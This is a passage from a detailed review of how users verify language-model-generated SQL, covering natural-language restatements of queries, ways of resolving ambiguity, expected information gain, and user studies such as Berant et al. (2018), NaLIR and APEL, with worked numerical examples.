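Leventidis and colleagues tested the diagrams in a preregistered study, which means that they published their hypotheses and plan of analysis before they collected the data. They recruited people online who had passed a short SQL test and gave them a tutorial that took two or three minutes. Each participant then saw nine queries, three as SQL, three as diagrams and three as both, and chose the correct meaning of each from four similar English sentences. The table compares the results with those for SQL alone:

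| What participants saw | Time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | 20% less (p < 0.001) | 21% fewer (p = 0.15) |
| Diagram and SQL | 1% less (p = 0.30) | 17% fewer (p = 0.16) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the diagrams had no effect. The evidence that people read the diagrams faster is therefore strong, but the evidence that they made fewer mistakes is weak, as Leventidis and colleagues write. In a later article, *Principles of Query Visualization*, Gatterbauer, Dunne and colleagues (2022) state without qualification that users needed less time and made fewer errors, which is more than the study established.

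The study was also smaller than planned. The researchers had calculated that they needed 84 participants, but had only 42 after excluding 38 for rushing or cheating. Towards the end, many people were getting every question right in less than 30 seconds.

The bigger problem for the manager is that everyone in the study knew SQL. The researchers compared diagrams with SQL, not with a plain-language restatement, and used English sentences to check whether participants had understood the diagrams. Gatterbauer and colleagues argue that text and lists don't readily reveal a query's overall pattern. But they also say that it is harder to be precise in a picture than in text, which matters here because the choice between readings A to D depends on precise details.

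### Letting a language model write the text

A language model could restate reading B as "the total value of orders placed in 2025, not counting refunded orders". This is much easier to read than the rule-based versions, but nothing guarantees that it matches the query.

The faulty version of reading B has no end date. A rule-based restatement would give only the start date, but a model that has seen the manager's question might still write "orders placed in 2025", because that is what the manager asked for. The manager would see that this matches the question and approve the wrong query. A system can reduce this risk by not showing the question to the model that writes the restatement, though the model can still guess what the query was meant to do.

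*Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, which reflect the computation that produced the answer. A restatement is useful as a check only if it is faithful. One that is merely plausible can do harm by giving users a reason to trust a query they might otherwise have questioned.

The most direct test of this problem uses Python programs. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, had a model explain a program in plain English, made a small change that altered what the program did, and had the model explain the new version without seeing the old one. A researcher then checked whether the change was recognisable from the two explanations. On 50 human-written programs with three changes each, the results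 were:

| Kind of change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A line removed, repeated or moved | 46% | 76% |
| A comparison or other operator changed | 44% | 88% |
| A number or other value changed | 58% | 92% |
| All changes | 49.3% | 85.3% |

This is close to what a user does with a list of candidates. Two candidates may differ by a single condition, and the user can choose between them only if the restatements show the difference. With GPT-5.2, about one change in seven did not show up in the restatement. The researcher knew what each change was, so an ordinary reader would probably miss more.

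Khatib and colleagues found that the explanations failed in two ways. Some were too general and left out the detail that had changed. Others described what the original program did, or what a program of that kind normally does. In one case, a function still printed the label "Wallet:" but now listed the contents of customers' shopping carts, and GPT-4 said it printed their wallet balances.

SQL queries can contain misleading labels too. A query can label its result as net revenue, as in `SUM(amount) AS net_revenue`, without excluding refunds. A model that relies on the label will describe the query as calculating net revenue.

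Results for SQL could be better than these, because many queries are shorter than the programs in the test and GPT-4 did much better on simple programs than on complex ones. Models newer than GPT-5.2 may also do better. But the changes in the test often broke a well-known algorithm, and in more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2 picked up the change, it also pointed out that something was wrong. A query that counts refunded orders breaks no well-known pattern, so a model may be less likely to pick up the error.

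A model's tendency to describe what code was meant to do can be useful for other purposes. *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) has a model summarise faulty code in the hope that the summary will recover the intended behaviour and make the fault easier to repair. But a user checking a query needs a summary of what the query actually does, including any faults.

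### How faithful are model-written descriptions of SQL?

Few studies have directly measured how accurate these restatements are. Al-Lawati, Lucas and Mitra noted in *Semantic Captioning* (2025) that researchers had paid much less attention to turning SQL into language than to the reverse. They had GPT-4o write three questions for each of 879 benchmark queries, then criticise and improve them. Three evaluators, two of whom had co-written the paper, compared the questions with the SQL and kept 2,559 of the 2,637, or 97%.

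This result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary restatement is right. The researchers had picked the best three of six versions by comparing them with a human-written question, which a real system wouldn't have. The queries were also meant to answer those questions correctly. To reveal a silent error, a restatement has to describe the query accurately when the query doesn't match the question, and this test included few such cases, if any.

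For the rest of the study, Al-Lawati and colleagues scored several models by how closely their text resembled the reference text. Such scores are a poor measure of faithfulness. For example, "revenue from orders placed in 2025" and "revenue from orders shipped in 2025" differ by only one word, so they would score as very similar, although they describe different readings, A and C.

*SQL-Exchange* (2025) presents a system that adapts queries to new databases and writes a question for each one. The questions matched the SQL in 82–90% of cases for Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 54–76% for GPT-4o-mini, depending on the dataset. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the matches, and it had agreed with human judges on 85% of a smaller set. It is hard to tell how many of the reported mismatches come from bad questions and how many from bad judgements. Both models that wrote the questions are also now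 old.

None of these studies reports how often readers can tell from a current model's restatement that a query is wrong, which is the figure the manager would need. The experiment by Khatib and colleagues would be easy to repeat with SQL by removing the condition on refunds, asking for a new restatement and checking whether it changes. Another approach is to tie the text more closely to the query. In the medical-records system, the model pairs each step of its explanation with SQL that can run on its own, and the researchers measure whether the steps agree with the final query and with the database.

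### What a faithful restatement can still hide

A restatement can describe every part of a query correctly and still mislead. The simplest case is a condition missing from the query itself. For reading A, the STEPS rules would correctly produce the table, the two dates and the sum, but the restatement would leave out refunds because the query has no condition on them. To notice the gap, the manager would have to think of refunds unprompted or see reading B next to reading A. A system could add "including refunded orders" only if it had detected that refunds matter, and the models in the ARCS benchmark often missed this kind of ambiguity.

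A join can count the same money twice. Suppose the manager wants reading B only for orders that went by courier. This information is in a second table called `parcels`, which has one row for each parcel. Order 1 went out in one parcel and order 3 in two, all by courier. When the query joins the tables, it gets three rows:

| Order | amount | Parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | P1 |
| 3 | 200 | P2 |
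| 3 | 200 | P3 |

The query adds up the amounts and returns 500 instead of 300 because it counts order 3 twice. The rule-based text would begin "In table orders and table parcels" and end "Return the sum value of the amount". Both phrases are accurate, but neither shows the double counting. A user can spot the repeated row in the intermediate result here, but would struggle to find it among thousands. A small sample would be easier to check, provided that it included an order with two parcels.

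Automatic tests can miss a query's failure to remove duplicates too. One query in *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) lacked `DISTINCT`, the keyword that removes them, but still returned the expected result because the test database had no duplicates.

Even a fixed phrase can mean something different in English and in SQL. Suppose a fifth order has an empty `status` cell because nobody has filled it in yet. In English, this order's status "is not refunded". In SQL, comparing an empty cell with "refunded" gives neither true nor false, and `WHERE` keeps only the rows for which the condition is true. Reading B would therefore leave the order out, although its restatement suggests that the order is included. The STEPS rules, which Tian and colleagues say guarantee an accurate translation, do ensure that the same symbol always gets the same phrase. They don't ensure that the reader will take the phrase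 to mean what the symbol means in SQL.

A restatement can't be clearer than the column names it uses. *Automatic database description generation for Text-to-SQL* (2025) gives the example of a table with the columns `isPromo` and `promoType`. A model asked to find promotions may pick `promoType`, although `isPromo` records whether something is a promotion. A user who reads "promo type" in the restatement has little reason to suspect a mistake.

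The `amount` column in the manager's table might include sales tax. The restatement "the sum value of the amount" would then match the query but not show the manager that the total includes tax. A list of readable column names can make this worse. If someone has entered "revenue" as the readable name for `amount`, the restatement will use the manager's own word for a figure that isn't revenue.

A short description of each column would help, but whoever writes it has to know what the column contains. In the 2025 study, machine-written descriptions improved the accuracy of three text-to-SQL models by 0.93% on average, only 39% of the improvement from human-written ones. A model can often infer that `isPromo` means "is promotional", but it can't infer from the numbers 100, 50, 200 and 80 whether they include tax.

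## Should users choose between whole queries or settle one difference at a time?

Even if every restatement is accurate, the list may be too long to read. The manager's two ambiguity points give only four candidate queries, but each further point with two readings doubles the list. If the system asks about each point separately, a further point adds only two options:

| Ambiguity points | Whole queries to compare | Options in separate questions |
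|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 |

With two points to settle, the manager sees four options whether choosing between whole queries or answering a separate question about each point. With five, separate questions give a much shorter list of options. The ARCS question about each nation's revenue has 32 valid queries, but four multiple-choice questions with ten options in total would cover them all. So many valid queries are unusual, since the benchmark's questions average about four.

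Vague words are a problem for any list of whole queries. If a user asks for customers with a "high transaction amount", the cut-off could be any number, but the list can offer only a few.

### Separating the differences

Hu and colleagues designed an interface that keeps the choices apart:

1. A language model lists the ambiguity points in the question and the possible readings of each.
2. The user answers one multiple-choice question per point. For a vague threshold, they move a slider and choose between "more than" and "at least". They can also reject a point that isn't really ambiguous.
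3. A model writes the SQL for the chosen combination and runs it. If the user changes a choice, they see the new query and its result, and can compare them with the old ones.

The manager would get one question about the date and one about refunds. The interface relies on people finding it easier to recognise the right option than to come up with it. In an open conversation, the manager would have to explain what "revenue" means in their own words.

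AtomSQL, which gives the same question to several models, instead highlights the parts of a query where the models' versions differ and lists the alternatives beside them. Mazumder and colleagues designed it as an alternative to clarification dialogues, in which the user answers questions without seeing the candidate queries behind them. In their example of "two older students who have two pets", such a dialogue might ask whether the user means exactly two pets or at least two, but the user wouldn't learn that "older" was also ambiguous.

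AtomSQL also remembers the user's choices and applies them to later questions. This saves time if the manager usually wants refunds left out, but if they want refunds included for one question, AtomSQL could leave them out without warning.

### Comparing the results

Users can also compare what the readings return. Yin and colleagues give the example "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas." The database returns two places if the price applies to both, and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. AIR runs both queries and shows the number of results beside each reading. It could likewise ask the manager to choose between 350 with refunded orders and 300 without them. Yin and colleagues did not test how useful people find these questions.

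*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) describes APEL, a system that lets people choose a query by judging examples of input data and output, without reading any description of the query. University students who used it chose the right query more often than the model that had proposed the candidates. But examples can't distinguish between queries that always return the same result.

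Liang and colleagues use query results to decide whether a question is worth asking the user. Suppose a shop has three completed orders, worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order with no amount recorded. SQL skips the empty cell, so the total is $100 whether or not pending orders count. If the missing amount turns out to be $50, the total is $150 with pending orders and $100 without them, so it is worth asking which the user wants. If it is zero, the choice makes no difference. If the user has already said that only completed orders count, nobody needs to look up the missing amount.

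AskWise asks about a choice only after it has found two runs that differ in that choice alone and return different answers. Its test used 120 sales tasks, each with one choice about meaning and three about duplicate records, which makes 16 combinations. A system that asked about every choice needed four questions per task, and 79% of those questions had no effect on the answer. AskWise reached the right answer on every task and averaged fewer than one question. A system that asked nothing and ran one combination was wrong 30% of the time.

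The drawback of this saving is that AskWise ran about 13 of the 16 combinations per task. The test was also limited to yes-or-no answers from a simulated user who always told the truth.

### Which question should come first?

If the user may stop after one or two questions, the system should ask the most useful question first. A common measure of usefulness is expected information gain, the amount by which an answer is likely to reduce uncertainty about which query the user wants.

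The uncertainty, or entropy, of a set of readings with probabilities *p* is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely readings have an uncertainty of one bit, and four have two bits. Suppose the system gives readings A to D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The uncertainty is then

0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.85 bits

To find the gain from a question, the system works out the uncertainty that would remain after each possible answer, weights it by the probability of that answer, and subtracts the total from 1.85:

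| Question | Answer | Probability | Readings left | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds? | counted | 0.6 | A (67%), C (33%) | 0.92 |
| Refunds? | left out | 0.4 | B (75%), D (25%) | 0.81 |
| Date? | order date | 0.7 | A (57%), B (43%) | 0.99 |
| Date? | ship date | 0.3 | C (67%), D (33%) | 0.92 |

Asking about refunds leaves 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.88 bits on average, so it removes 0.97. Asking about the date leaves 0.97 and removes 0.88. The question about refunds removes more because its answer is harder to predict, at 60 to 40 instead of 70 to 30, so the system should ask it first.

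If the manager answers both questions, the order makes no difference. If they answer only one, the system has to guess the other answer. After the question about refunds, it would guess A or B and be right 70% of the time. After the question about the date, it would guess A or C and be right 60% of the time.

In *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on 290 questions from the Spider benchmark for which the model gave its top query a probability below 0.7. Their system stops asking the user clarifying questions when one candidate is likely enough, so the order can affect the outcome. Execution accuracy was 76.6% when the system asked the highest-gain clarifying question first and 70.1% when it asked in random order. The advantage may be larger, because their separate results for easy, medium, hard and extra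 hard benchmark questions imply an average of 67.5% for random order.

The formula does not account for how much a difference matters. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for sales employees who joined after 2020, and the candidates differ in the start date and the columns to display. Each difference splits the probability 60 to 40, so asking about either one has a gain of 0.97 bits. But the date determines which employees appear, while the columns only determine what the user sees about them.

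Chan and colleagues deal with part of this problem in PleaSQLarify by grouping the queries by their results before choosing a question:

1. A language model generates many queries for the same question, 50 in their tests.
2. The system runs them on a test database and groups those with similar results.
3. It finds the clauses, or combinations of clauses, that are more common in one group than in the whole set.
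4. It asks the user to accept or reject the combination with the highest expected information gain.
5. It discards the queries that don't fit the answer, groups the rest again and repeats the process until one query is left.

In simulated tests on the Ambrosia benchmark, three to five questions were often enough to narrow the candidates to queries with the same meaning. Other ways of ordering the questions could require many more.

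Measuring uncertainty about the final answer instead of the query has a different problem, which is that it can miss settings that affect the answer. Suppose the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two settings is on, and each is equally likely to be on or off. Learning one setting still leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, so the measured gain from asking about it is zero, even though the two settings together decide the answer. AskWise finds such cases because it checks whether changing one setting alone changes the result.

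Finding the best question may not be worth much effort. In Liang and colleagues' sales tasks, one version of AskWise asked the first question known to matter, while another waited until it could prove which question had the highest gain, by a related measure. The second version asked only 0.025 fewer questions per task and ran 0.62 more queries.

Information gain also does not account for the effort of answering. A list of all four restated readings would remove all 1.85 bits of uncertainty in a single choice. The longest list would always score highest by this measure alone, even if it had 32 queries on it.

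### The ARCS comparison

Hu and colleagues compared three ways of settling ambiguities, using o4-mini to run the interaction with the simulated user. In the structured version, the user chose a reading for each ambiguity point. In the conversation, they answered open questions one at a time. In the third version, adapted from Saparina and Lapata's method of writing out the meanings first, they chose from a list of sentences that each restated the whole question:

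| Method | Right result | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| Structured choices | 42.44% | 18 |
| Conversation, no limit | 43.73% | 34 |
| Conversation, at most five questions | 39.87% | 31 |
| Conversation, at most three questions | 39.55% | 27 |
| Conversation, one question | 31.51% | 20 |
| Whole-sentence readings | 28.94% | 39 |

Structured choices and unlimited conversation were about equally accurate, differing by only four of the 311 tasks, but structured choices took about half the effort. When the conversation was short enough to take a similar amount of effort, it was 11 percentage points less accurate.

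Effort here means the number of tokens the simulated user wrote plus a tenth of the number it read. Choosing an option takes far fewer tokens than writing a reply, so the formula favours multiple choice. It also counts reading ten easy words as the same effort as reading ten confusing ones.

Whole-sentence readings did about as well as the other methods on questions with one ambiguity point and much worse on questions with several. This doesn't show that people are bad at choosing between whole readings, because the model had to write out the complete list itself and may have left out the right one. A system could instead find each ambiguity point separately and have a program combine the options. Two options for the date and two for refunds would produce all four readings.

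### What a simulated user can't show

The instructions given to the simulated user in ARCS include the intended reading of every ambiguity point. When the system asks a question, the simulated user first identifies the relevant points and then answers from those alone. Hu and colleagues added the first step because a simpler version kept revealing answers to questions the system hadn't asked.

This makes it a good test of whether the system asks the right questions, but not of whether people understand them. The simulated user's goal is set in advance, while a real manager may never have considered whether revenue should be counted by order date or ship date. The manager can also misread an option, lose patience or pick the first one that looks familiar.

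Mistakes add up when there are several questions. If a user answers each one correctly 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, they get two questions right 90% of the time and five right only 77% of the time. Choosing once from a list avoids this, but users can also choose wrongly from a list of 32 similar sentences.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and seldom objected when the system made a mistake. This made the tasks easier and raised success rates above those for real people. Generally more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

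There is no simple way to correct for this. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) warns that a simulator can write naturally while approving a faulty result or overlooking a requirement. In that study, none of four sets of simulator tests detected a simulator that favoured one system, although its bias changed the systems' scores and rankings.

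These studies involved conversations, so the exact differences may not apply to multiple-choice questions about a database. But their results are a good reason not to treat the 42% in ARCS as the accuracy real users would achieve.

### What happened with real people

Hu and colleagues also ran a small study with eight people who regularly analysed tables and used language models. Each person asked three questions with the structured interface and three with the conversational one. Half started with each. Two of the three questions came from the benchmark, and participants made up the third themselves. They then rated both systems from 1 to 7:

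| Measure | Conversation | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.50 | 2.75 |
| Time pressure | 2.50 | 2.38 |
| Effort | 3.50 | 2.63 |
| Frustration | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| Confidence in the result | 5.25 | 5.38 |
| Clarity of the interpretation | 5.13 | 5.75 |

People found the structured version less tiring and less frustrating, which fits the simulated results. But with eight participants, the difference in confidence amounts to one person giving a rating one point higher. Hu and colleagues report no accuracy figures for this study, so it doesn't show whether either interface led to more correct answers. The study also didn't include a list of whole readings.

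An older study, *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015), did count people's errors, though on a different task. Its 29 participants extracted data from text files by highlighting examples, from which the system wrote a small program. Sometimes they had only this basic interface. Sometimes they could also read the program in English and replace parts of it with alternatives, and sometimes the system asked them which of several outputs was right.

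Participants made fewer errors with either addition than with the basic interface. The evidence was stronger for the questions about output (p = 0.01) than for the editable program (p = 0.06), but the two did not differ significantly. Neither addition slowed people down.

The larger difference was in how many people used them. When the system offered questions about output, 93% of participants used them, but only 45% used the view of the program. Most of those who did didn't report trying the alternatives. Mayer and colleagues suspect that people with the program view may have made fewer errors simply because they spent more time looking at the screen. The difference in use suggests that users are more likely to answer a direct question than to explore highlighted alternatives on their own, which could be a problem for an interface like AtomSQL's.

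PleaSQLarify asks users questions and also lets them explore the candidates freely. Chan and colleagues tested it on 12 computer science students and professionals who all knew some SQL. Participants read an ambiguous question about a small film database and said what they took it to mean. They then explored the candidates, explained how they differed and tried to find the query that matched their own reading. Each person worked through five questions, with three such subtasks for each. Participants completed 84.4% of the subtasks, counting partial solutions as complete.

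Seven of the 12 people failed to find their original reading for at least one question. When prompted to consider alternatives, they settled on a different reading that satisfied them. Five people found a query they preferred to the one they had in mind. Four said they hadn't realised a question was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One of these four, looking at films "lasting 2 hours", noticed only then that the phrase could mean exactly two hours or longer.

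Changing their minds can help or hurt users, depending on the task. Someone exploring a film database may discover a better question, but a manager who needs revenue by ship date for an official report makes a mistake if they settle for revenue by order date because the right query isn't offered. The candidates came from a fixed set of about 50, and four participants felt restricted by it. Two thought the system guided them too strongly, and one of them described the work as "validating more, rather than being in control".

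Participants found that answering the system's ordered questions took less effort than going through individual clauses (3.25 against 4.42 on a seven-point scale). But five said the changing order sometimes made their progress harder to follow, and towards the end many turned to the panel that showed the predicted query. Everyone used the same system, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have done better with a simple list. They also chose between pieces of SQL, which the manager can't read.

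### What only the whole query shows

Choices that seem sensible separately can combine poorly. Suppose the manager asks for the average order value in 2025, by order date. The system asks whether revenue should include refunded orders, and the manager says no. It then asks which orders to count, and the manager chooses "all orders placed". The query divides 300, the revenue from orders 1 and 3, by three orders and returns 100. The count includes order 2, but the revenue doesn't. If the manager leaves order 2 out of both, the average is 150. A restatement such as "revenue from orders that were not refunded, divided by the number of all orders" shows both choices in one sentence, so the manager might notice the mismatch.

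Showing whole queries can also expose mistranslations. Even if the manager answers both questions correctly, the model may leave the year out of the query. Further questions about ambiguity would not catch this, because "2025" was never ambiguous, but the manager could notice that a restatement of the finished query does not mention the year.

Such errors are common enough to matter. Even when Hu and colleagues gave o4-mini the correct reading of every ambiguous point, it wrote the right query for only 62% of tasks. Their interface shows the finished SQL and its result, but someone who can't read SQL can judge the query only by its result. Marking disagreements between models would reveal the missing year only if at least one model had included it.

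A system can use both methods. For a question with many ambiguity points, it can ask about the differences first, then restate the resulting query in full so the user can reject it before relying on the answer. The user reads only one extra restatement, however many points the question has. The manager's question has only two ambiguity points, so the system can skip asking about them and show all four restated queries at once.

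## Do users pick the right query from a list?

Berant and colleagues' 2018 study is still the most direct test of the whole procedure. It gave participants restated candidate queries and a "None" option, and they didn't need to know any query language.

The researchers hired 35 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers had to be over 18 and live in an English-speaking country. Each judged 20 questions, which makes 700 judgements on 405 different questions. The questions were trivia that other workers had written about tables from Wikipedia. For each question, the test went as follows:

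1. The parser generated candidate queries, and the seven it ranked highest went on the list.
2. The worker saw a sentence and highlighted table cells for each candidate. The order was random, so it gave no hint of which query the parser preferred.
3. The worker marked the correct query or chose None.

One question was "Who has won the least amount of medals?" The parser's top query looked for the country with the fewest bronze medals. The worker chose a candidate that used the column of totals instead.

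| Method | Right query | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the parser's top query | 260 | 37.1% |
| Take the worker's choice | 312 | 44.6% |
| Take the worker's choice, or the top query after None | 341 | 48.7% |
| Ceiling (a right query was on the list) | 392 | 56.0% |

The workers beat the parser by 7.5 percentage points. Berant and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant at the 1% level, but their test treats the 700 judgements as independent even though each worker supplied 20 of them. When workers saw only the formal queries, without the explanations, they could not identify the correct ones.

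The parser in the 2018 study is long outdated. It could query only one table at a time, and its top query was wrong more than half the time. Hu and colleagues report that the best current systems score above 80% on Spider 2.0, which uses far more complicated databases. The 2018 study is therefore better evidence of how well people read restatements than of how much a list would help today.

A longer list would hardly have helped. The researchers took 100 questions for which none of the seven candidates was right, checked the next seven, and found a right query for only five of the questions. At that rate, doubling the list would have raised the share of questions with a right query on the list from 56% to about 58%. Workers picked a right query 80% of the time when the list contained one. If the extra reading had lowered that rate to 77%, the gain would have vanished. A longer list would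 also take longer to read, and workers already spent an average of 49 seconds on each list of seven, even with the cell highlights, which saved about 25 seconds per question.

### How often did users accept a wrong query?

The accuracy figures don't show how many silent errors the workers let through, because a None and a wrong choice both count as failures. Berant and colleagues don't report the two separately, but most of the breakdown can be calculated from their totals.

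The paper reports that workers succeeded in 78.4% of cases (549 of 700), either by identifying the correct query or by recognising that there wasn't one. Workers chose the right query 312 times, so the other 237 successes must have been correct uses of None. Falling back to the top query added 29 right answers (341 − 312), which means that workers chose None 29 times although the parser's top query was right.

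| Worker's choice | Right query on the list (392 cases) | Right query not on the list (308 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The right query | 312 | impossible |
| None | 29 to 80 | 237 |
| A wrong query | 0 to 51 | 71 |

The ranges come from 51 cases in which workers didn't pick a correct query that was on the list. The totals don't show whether they chose None or a wrong query.

When the right query was on the list, workers picked it 80% of the time (312 / 392). When it wasn't, they chose None 77% of the time (237 / 308). Overall, they accepted a wrong query in 71 to 122 of the 700 cases, or roughly 10 to 17%. Always accepting the parser's top query would have given 440 wrong queries (63%) and 260 right ones, so having workers choose from the list reduced wrong answers much more than it increased right ones.

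All of this depends on what the 78.4% measures. The paper's table describes it as the share of explanations that workers correctly identified as right or wrong, with seven explanations per question. The wording in the text is more plausible because it fits the reported average of 15.7 successes per worker on 20 questions. Also, if each list had at most one right query, a worker who always chose None would have judged 92% of the explanations correctly, which would make 78.4% a very poor score.

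The breakdown also makes the fallback look much less attractive, even though it has the highest accuracy of the three methods. Workers chose None between 266 and 317 times, and the parser's top query was right in only 29 of those cases, or about one in ten. In the remaining cases, of which there were at least 237, the fallback runs a wrong query that the user has just rejected. If the manager rejects all four revenue queries, the system should not run the first one.

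Workers were also better than the parser at picking out a right query. When one was among the seven, workers chose it 80% of the time, while the parser had ranked it first 66% of the time. In 132 cases the right query was on the list but not at the top, and workers must have found it in at least 81 of them.

Some of the wrong candidates were easy to reject. One question asked how many more ships sank in Lake Huron than in Lake Erie, and a candidate compared Lake Huron with Lake Superior. Another asked for the difference between the awards of two footballers, Gabriel Gervais and Mauricio Vincello, and the parser's top query compared Vincello with himself. A careful reader will notice the wrong name in either case. "Order date" and "ship date" are harder to tell apart because both fit the manager's question.

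The workers were also judging other people's questions, so they could not check the restatements against what they themselves had meant. The study therefore tested how well people catch mistranslations more than how well they resolve ambiguities. The manager has the advantage of knowing the business, while the workers were seeing each table for the first time.

### When does choosing lower accuracy?

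The condition that applied to the Turing system holds for any list. For choosing to add right answers, coverage (*c*) times the users' success rate when the right query is listed (*p*) has to exceed the top query's accuracy (*t*):

*c* × *p* > *t*

In the 2018 study, the list contained a correct query for 56% of questions, and workers picked correctly from those lists 80% of the time. That gave a correct query for about 45% of questions, compared with 37% for the parser alone. The workers needed a success rate of only 66% to beat the parser, whereas Turing's users would need 94% to beat theirs.

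Now suppose a better system's top query is right 80% of the time, and its list contains the right query 90% of the time. If users again pick the right query 80% of the time when it is listed, they end up with it for 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of the questions. Letting them choose improved the poorer system's results, but it lowers this system's accuracy by eight percentage points. To break even, users would have to pick the right query 89% of the time when it is listed.

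Ambiguous questions are the main exception. If readings A to D are equally likely and all four are on the list, the top query is right 25% of the time, so the manager only has to choose correctly slightly more often than that to do better.

Even when choosing lowers accuracy, it can reduce the number of wrong answers. Take the system with a top query that is right 80% of the time, and suppose that its users choose None as readily as the workers did in 2018. For every 100 questions, the results would be:

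| Result | Top query always runs | User chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 80 | 72 |
| Wrong answer | 20 | 2 to 14 |
| No answer | 0 | 14 to 26 |

The users lose eight right answers and avoid between 6 and 18 wrong ones. A manager who chooses None knows they have no revenue figure and can rephrase the question or ask a colleague, but one who gets 350 instead of 180 has no reason to do either. Losing eight right answers may be acceptable when the figure is going into an annual report, but probably isn't when someone is looking up film trivia.

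The benefit depends on whether users are willing to choose None when they are unsure which query is right. In this example, they miss the right query 18 times when it is on the list. If they picked a wrong query each time instead of None, there would be about 20 wrong answers, as many as without the list, and still eight fewer right ones.

### NaLIR and the errors nobody noticed

Li and Jagadish (2014), in *Constructing an Interactive Natural Language Interface for Relational Databases*, tested people who typed their own questions. Their system, NaLIR, explains how it interpreted each doubtful part of the question and offers up to five interpretations, with the one it ranks highest already selected. It doesn't show a list of whole queries. When the user changes a choice, NaLIR updates the later choices and the result.

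One example query for NaLIR is "Return authors who have more papers than Bob in VLDB after 2000." VLDB is the name of both a conference and a journal, so NaLIR prompts the user to choose one. The query also leaves unclear which of Bob's papers to count. To make the comparison fair, NaLIR restates the question with "in VLDB after 2000" applied to Bob as well. The user can remove that phrase to compare the other authors' VLDB papers with everything Bob has written.

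The 14 participants came from a university campus and knew little or no SQL. The researchers described the tasks in Chinese, which the participants spoke, so that nobody could copy English wording from the descriptions. Each participant did seven tasks with NaLIR's choices switched off, seven with them switched on, and seven on the Microsoft Academic Search website, where users narrow the results by clicking categories. They had three minutes per task.

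| Difficulty | NaLIR without choices | NaLIR with choices | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 26 of 32 | 34 of 34 | 20 of 33 |
| Medium | 23 of 34 | 34 of 34 | 18 of 32 |
| Hard | 15 of 32 | 20 of 30 | 18 of 33 |
| All | 64 of 98 | 88 of 98 | 56 of 98 |

Participants completed 88 tasks with NaLIR and 56 with this website, where they often couldn't find the right page. This shows that NaLIR was easier to use than the website, but not how much the choices contributed. Comparing the two versions of NaLIR is a better way to measure that. Participants completed 64 tasks without the choices and 88 with them, though practice may account for part of the increase because everyone used the version without choices first.

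The difference in silent errors was larger. Without choices, participants noticed only seven of their failures, five of them because the result was empty. Li and Jagadish report 32 failures in the text, but their tables add up to 34, so participants accepted either 25 or 27 wrong answers. Like the manager's revenue, most of these answers were counts or other aggregates that nobody could have checked without an explanation.

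When given a choice of interpretations, participants accepted only four wrong answers in 98 tasks. Li and Jagadish attribute all four to ambiguous wording in NaLIR's explanations. The ten failures were all on hard tasks, which could have so many interpretations that the right one was not always among the five shown.

Successful tasks took longer when users were shown choices. Simple ones took 48 seconds on average with choices and 34 without, while hard ones took 103 with choices and 51 without. As in the 2018 study, the technology is old, and a current model would presumably make fewer of the mistakes that NaLIR's users corrected.

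### Judging examples instead of sentences

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* questions whether people can recognise a complex query from a paraphrase. Its example is a request for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One candidate query finds the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, and returns the names that appear in both lists. This sounds right, and the paper suggests that even an SQL expert could miss the error. But if Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither student has both.

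Their system, APEL, makes such errors visible by building a tiny database on which the candidates disagree:

1. It generates large random databases and keeps the one that best separates the candidates, as measured by expected information gain.
2. It deletes rows until the database is small enough for a person to work out the answer, with 30 rows as the limit.
3. It runs the candidates and shows up to six different results, along with "none of the above".
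4. The person picks the result that answers the question. APEL raises the probability of the candidates that returned it and, if necessary, repeats the process with another database.

Three rows would be enough to tell apart the four readings of the manager's question. If the table contained only orders 1, 2 and 4, readings A to D would return 150, 100, 230 and 180. The manager could work out the revenue by hand and pick the matching figure without reading any restatement.

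APEL doesn't rule out a candidate after one answer, because people make mistakes. It initially assumes that a person knows the right result 70% of the time and otherwise picks an option at random. Suppose reading D starts with a probability of 0.1 and the manager picks 180 from five options, including "none of the above". If D is the intended reading, the chance of this answer is 0.7 + 0.3 / 5 = 0.76. If it isn't, the chance is 0.3 / 5 = 0.06. The new probability of D is therefore

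(0.1 × 0.76) / (0.1 × 0.76 + 0.9 × 0.06) = 0.58

A second answer in favour of D, on another database that separates all four readings, would raise it to 0.95.

The test of APEL used 240 questions from the Spider benchmark, after 61 of the reference queries were corrected. The candidates came from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Eleven university students who had never used SQL watched a 12-minute video and then judged the examples, with a bonus for accuracy. On average, two or three students worked on each question, and the databases had about eight rows.

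| Difficulty | Codex's top query right | Right after judging examples | Right query among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 91% |
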